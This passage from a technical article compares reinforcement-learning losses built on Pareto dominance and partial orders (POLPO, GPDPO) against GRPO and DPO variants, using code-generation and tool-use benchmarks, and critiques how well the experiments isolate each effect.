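| GRPO | All-pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | Pass rate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Partial-order likelihood | All-pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
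| Partial-order likelihood | Pass rate | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Partial-order likelihood (POLPO) | Pareto dominance | 5 | 5 | 5 |

POLPO needed roughly 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. The last three rows use the same loss and settings, so the differences between them come only from the order.

In FizzBuzz with divisors 3 and 11, 33 is the only number from 1 to 60 that requires "FizzBuzz". A program that checks for 3 and then for 11 gets only 33 wrong, so it passes 59 of the 60 tests. One that checks for 33 and then for 3, but never for 11, passes 56. The first program has a higher pass rate, even though a correct program has to begin with the check for 33. Under Pareto dominance, the two programs are incomparable because each passes a test that the other fails, and a correct program dominates both.

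The training runs fit this explanation. After 153,600 programs, the GRPO policy trained on pass rates passed 98.07% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

The all-pass reward fails here mainly because correct programs are rare. When Yamashita and colleagues limited the divisors to 15 or less, with 3 and 5 as the target, GRPO with that reward succeeded in all five runs. POLPO also succeeded in all five, using fewer programs.

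### Separating the order from the loss on MBPP

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 374 problems and tested them on another 500. Two of their baselines use the same Pareto order as POLPO with a different loss:

- DPO on Pareto pairs applies the ordinary DPO loss to every pair in which one response dominates the other.
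- GraphDPO takes each response that dominates at least one other and raises its chance of coming first among itself and the responses it dominates.

With one correct and two wrong programs, GraphDPO and POLPO have the same loss. With two correct programs and one wrong, GraphDPO has a separate term for each correct program, while POLPO uses the probability that the wrong program comes last. The two losses differed by more than a constant factor in about 80% to 90% of the groups where at least one program dominated another.

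Another baseline, GRPO-Pareto, uses the Pareto order in GRPO's update. It sets each response's advantage to the weight that POLPO's loss would give that response if all the responses' scores were equal. The table shows the share of test problems on which the model's program passed every test, with means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Order or reward | Learning rate, in millionths (0.6B, 4B) | 0.6B | 4B |
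|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 30.00% | 62.40% |
| GRPO | All-pass | 2, 1 | 41.47 ± 0.95% | 66.53 ± 0.31% |
| GRPO | Pass rate | 2, 1 | 42.47 ± 0.64% | 66.60 ± 0.53% |
| GRPO-Pareto | Pareto | 2, 1 | 40.53 ± 0.42% | 66.20 ± 0.35% |
| DPO on pairs | Pareto | 2, 1 | 39.73 ± 2.30% | 66.27 ± 0.76% |
| GraphDPO | Pareto | 2, 5 | 41.27 ± 1.42% | 65.87 ± 0.99% |
| Partial-order likelihood | All-pass | 2, 1 | 39.93 ± 1.70% | 66.40 ± 0.69% |
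| Partial-order likelihood | Pass rate | 5, 5 | 42.00 ± 1.91% | 67.40 ± 2.11% |
| POLPO | Pareto | 5, 5 | 44.73 ± 0.61% | 67.93 ± 0.83% |

POLPO scored highest with both models. It beat GRPO with pass rates by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one.

Comparing POLPO with the same likelihood applied to pass rates best isolates the effect of the partial order. Switching from pass rates to Pareto dominance raised the score by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. The standard errors of these differences are about 1.2 and 1.3 points, so three runs aren't enough to establish either gain.

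The partial order could also make little difference on MBPP. At most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's contained both a dominated response and a pair with conflicting results. In nearly all the other groups, the better program passed every test the worse one did, so pass rates and Pareto dominance gave the same ranking.

When all the losses used the Pareto order, POLPO beat the other three by 3.5 to 5.0 points for the smaller model and 1.7 to 2.1 for the larger one. Under GRPO's update, the Pareto order did slightly worse than pass rates. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement appears to depend on both the Pareto order and the likelihood.

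This conclusion depends on ablations that changed more than one thing. GRPO-Pareto used learning rates chosen for ordinary GRPO, which were 2.5 and 5 times lower than POLPO's. The likelihood probably can't explain the gap between GRPO-Pareto and POLPO, because β, which scales the implicit rewards, was only 0.001. At that value, training must change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of $e^{100}$ before their scores differ by 0.1, and even that lowers the weight on a single comparison only from 0.50 to 0.475. POLPO's weights therefore probably stayed close to GRPO-Pareto's. The gap more likely comes from the learning rates, or from GRPO averaging over the tokens in each response while POLPO sums over them.

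Conflicting results were more common on APPS, which has harder problems and more tests than MBPP. There, 14% to 23% of groups had a genuinely partial order. POLPO solved 25.9% of the test problems, compared with 23.3% for GRPO with pass rates and 24.3% for the best baseline, with one training run per method. Yamashita and colleagues didn't run the likelihood on pass rates on APPS, which would have tested the value of the open pairs better than MBPP could.

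### Ordinary DPO comes close on instructions

The choice of loss made little difference on IFM5, a set of prompts with one to five checkable instructions, such as length or format. Averaged over three runs, POLPO satisfied every instruction on 61.3% of the prompts, and DPO trained on Pareto pairs did so on 61.0%. GraphDPO reached 59.6% and GRPO with pass rates 57.1%. The configuration for this experiment lists a single learning rate, which supports the suspicion that the learning rate contributed to POLPO's larger lead on MBPP.

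POLPO and pairwise DPO beat GRPO by four points, but this isn't clear evidence for partial orders either. Only 8.9% of the groups had a genuinely partial order at the start of training, and only 1.4% did at the end of POLPO's training. GRPO also had an explicit KL penalty that POLPO lacked. A policy trained on pass rates with a DPO-style loss might have done about as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

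### Recovering comparisons that a filter discards

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds Pareto comparisons to an ordinary policy update. The method, Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization, builds on GD²PO, which computes a separate advantage for each reward, then ignores any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another.

They trained models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. The other rose from 0 to 1 with the length of the model's written reasoning and reached its maximum at 512 words. Here is an invented group of four:

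| Response | Correctness | Length | Correctness minus mean | Length minus mean | GD²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 | Ignores it |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.3 | Uses it |
| c | 2 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Uses it |
| d | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.2 | Ignores it |

GD²PO ignores a, the most correct response, because its reasoning is short. But a is better than b on both rewards. GPDPO recovers this comparison, along with d over b and c over d, by adding a loss for every dominance pair that includes an ignored response. For a better response $w$ and a worse one $l$, the loss is

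$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(w)-u(l)]\big),$$

where $u$ is the average change per token in a response's log-probability since the policy generated the group. Only the ignored responses receive a gradient from this loss, and the others serve as fixed points of comparison. At the start of the update every $u$ is zero, so the loss pushes a up, while d's win over b and its loss to c cancel out. The pair a and c stays open, because a is more correct and c has longer reasoning.

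Such comparisons are common. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on these two rewards and examined the responses that GD²PO ignored. Of these, 23% contained exactly the right tool calls, and 88% dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group. The filter was also unstable, since enlarging a group from 4 to 64 responses changed whether it ignored a response in 16% of cases.

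The table shows accuracy on API-Bank, a test with 597 questions about tool use. The settings with three rewards added one for correct formatting.

| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO, no filter | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, two rewards | 60.47% | 60.97% | 62.48% | 64.99% |
| 4B, two rewards | 64.82% | 65.49% | 64.66% | 66.00% |
| 1.7B, three rewards | 59.80% | 61.14% | 62.48% | 63.32% |
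| 4B, three rewards | 64.15% | 62.31% | 63.32% | 65.33% |

GPDPO came first in all four settings. Each result comes from a single selected run, and GPDPO led the best baseline by 3 to 15 questions, so its consistency across settings is more persuasive than any one result.

When Xu and colleagues required a response to be strictly better on every reward, accuracy in the first setting fell by 1.51 points (nine questions), to 63.48%. Doubling the weight on the added loss lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.84 points, so the effect of the stricter rule is uncertain.

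In a GD²PO run, the stricter rule would have removed 88% of the 52,421 dominance pairs. More than half of all the pairs (29,229) matched equally correct responses that differed only in reasoning length. Most of the recovered comparisons therefore trained the policy to write longer reasoning, whether or not the extra length helped. Pareto dominance doesn't prevent this, because when the other rewards tie, a flawed reward alone determines which response dominates.

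Ranking pairs by the sum of their rewards gave an accuracy of 61.81%, lower than GD²PO with no added comparisons. This is more direct evidence for leaving conflicting pairs unranked than POLPO's results on MBPP, because the sum also ranks the pairs that Pareto dominance does not. This result too comes from a single run.

### Groups that provide no signal

If no response in a group dominates another, the partial-order likelihood is 1 for any scores, and the group contributes nothing to training. In language-model experiments, Yamashita and colleagues found that at most about 1% of groups had different results but no dominated response. This is probably because programs that fail one test often fail others.

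Far more groups gave no signal because all their responses had identical results. On IFM5, their share rose from 52% before training to 85% after it. In many of these groups, every response had passed every check, so there was nothing left to learn. Among the groups with at least one failure, POLPO had a signal in 32% at the end of training, compared with 42% for GRPO with pass rates.

Scores for qualities such as thoroughness and encouragement could behave quite differently. With ten independent criteria, a group of eight responses would contain a dominated one less than 6% of the time. Sampling more responses would raise that chance, but the exact likelihood would require more computation. Yamashita and colleagues suggest looking for sampling strategies that produce more verified improvements.

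### Conflicting tests and conflicting values

Two programs may each pass a test that the other fails, but such conflicts are normally temporary, because a correct program passes both tests and dominates both programs. Leaving the pair unranked does little harm, since the policy can still learn from any better program it finds.

The blunt and encouraging answers in the short-story example may have no such successor. If more of one quality means less of the other, many answers are undominated, and a policy that produces only those has nothing more to learn from Pareto dominance. The likelihood then doesn't determine how often the policy should be blunt.

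A tie loss in DPO holds the policy near the reference policy's balance between two responses, which an open pair also does not do. POLPO has no separate KL penalty, so if training on other prompts makes the policy blunter in general, nothing in its loss for A and B would counteract the change, even though no judge ever preferred bluntness. A developer who wants the policy to keep offering both kinds of answer would have to add a separate objective for that.

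Yamashita and colleagues point out that the likelihood works with any rule that produces a strict partial order, not only Pareto dominance or automatic tests. Interval dominance and the unanimous rankings of a reward-model ensemble both qualify, so a developer could train a policy only on comparisons that every member of the ensemble supports. The POLPO and GPDPO experiments didn't test this, and they didn't derive the order from human judgements or a learned reward model.
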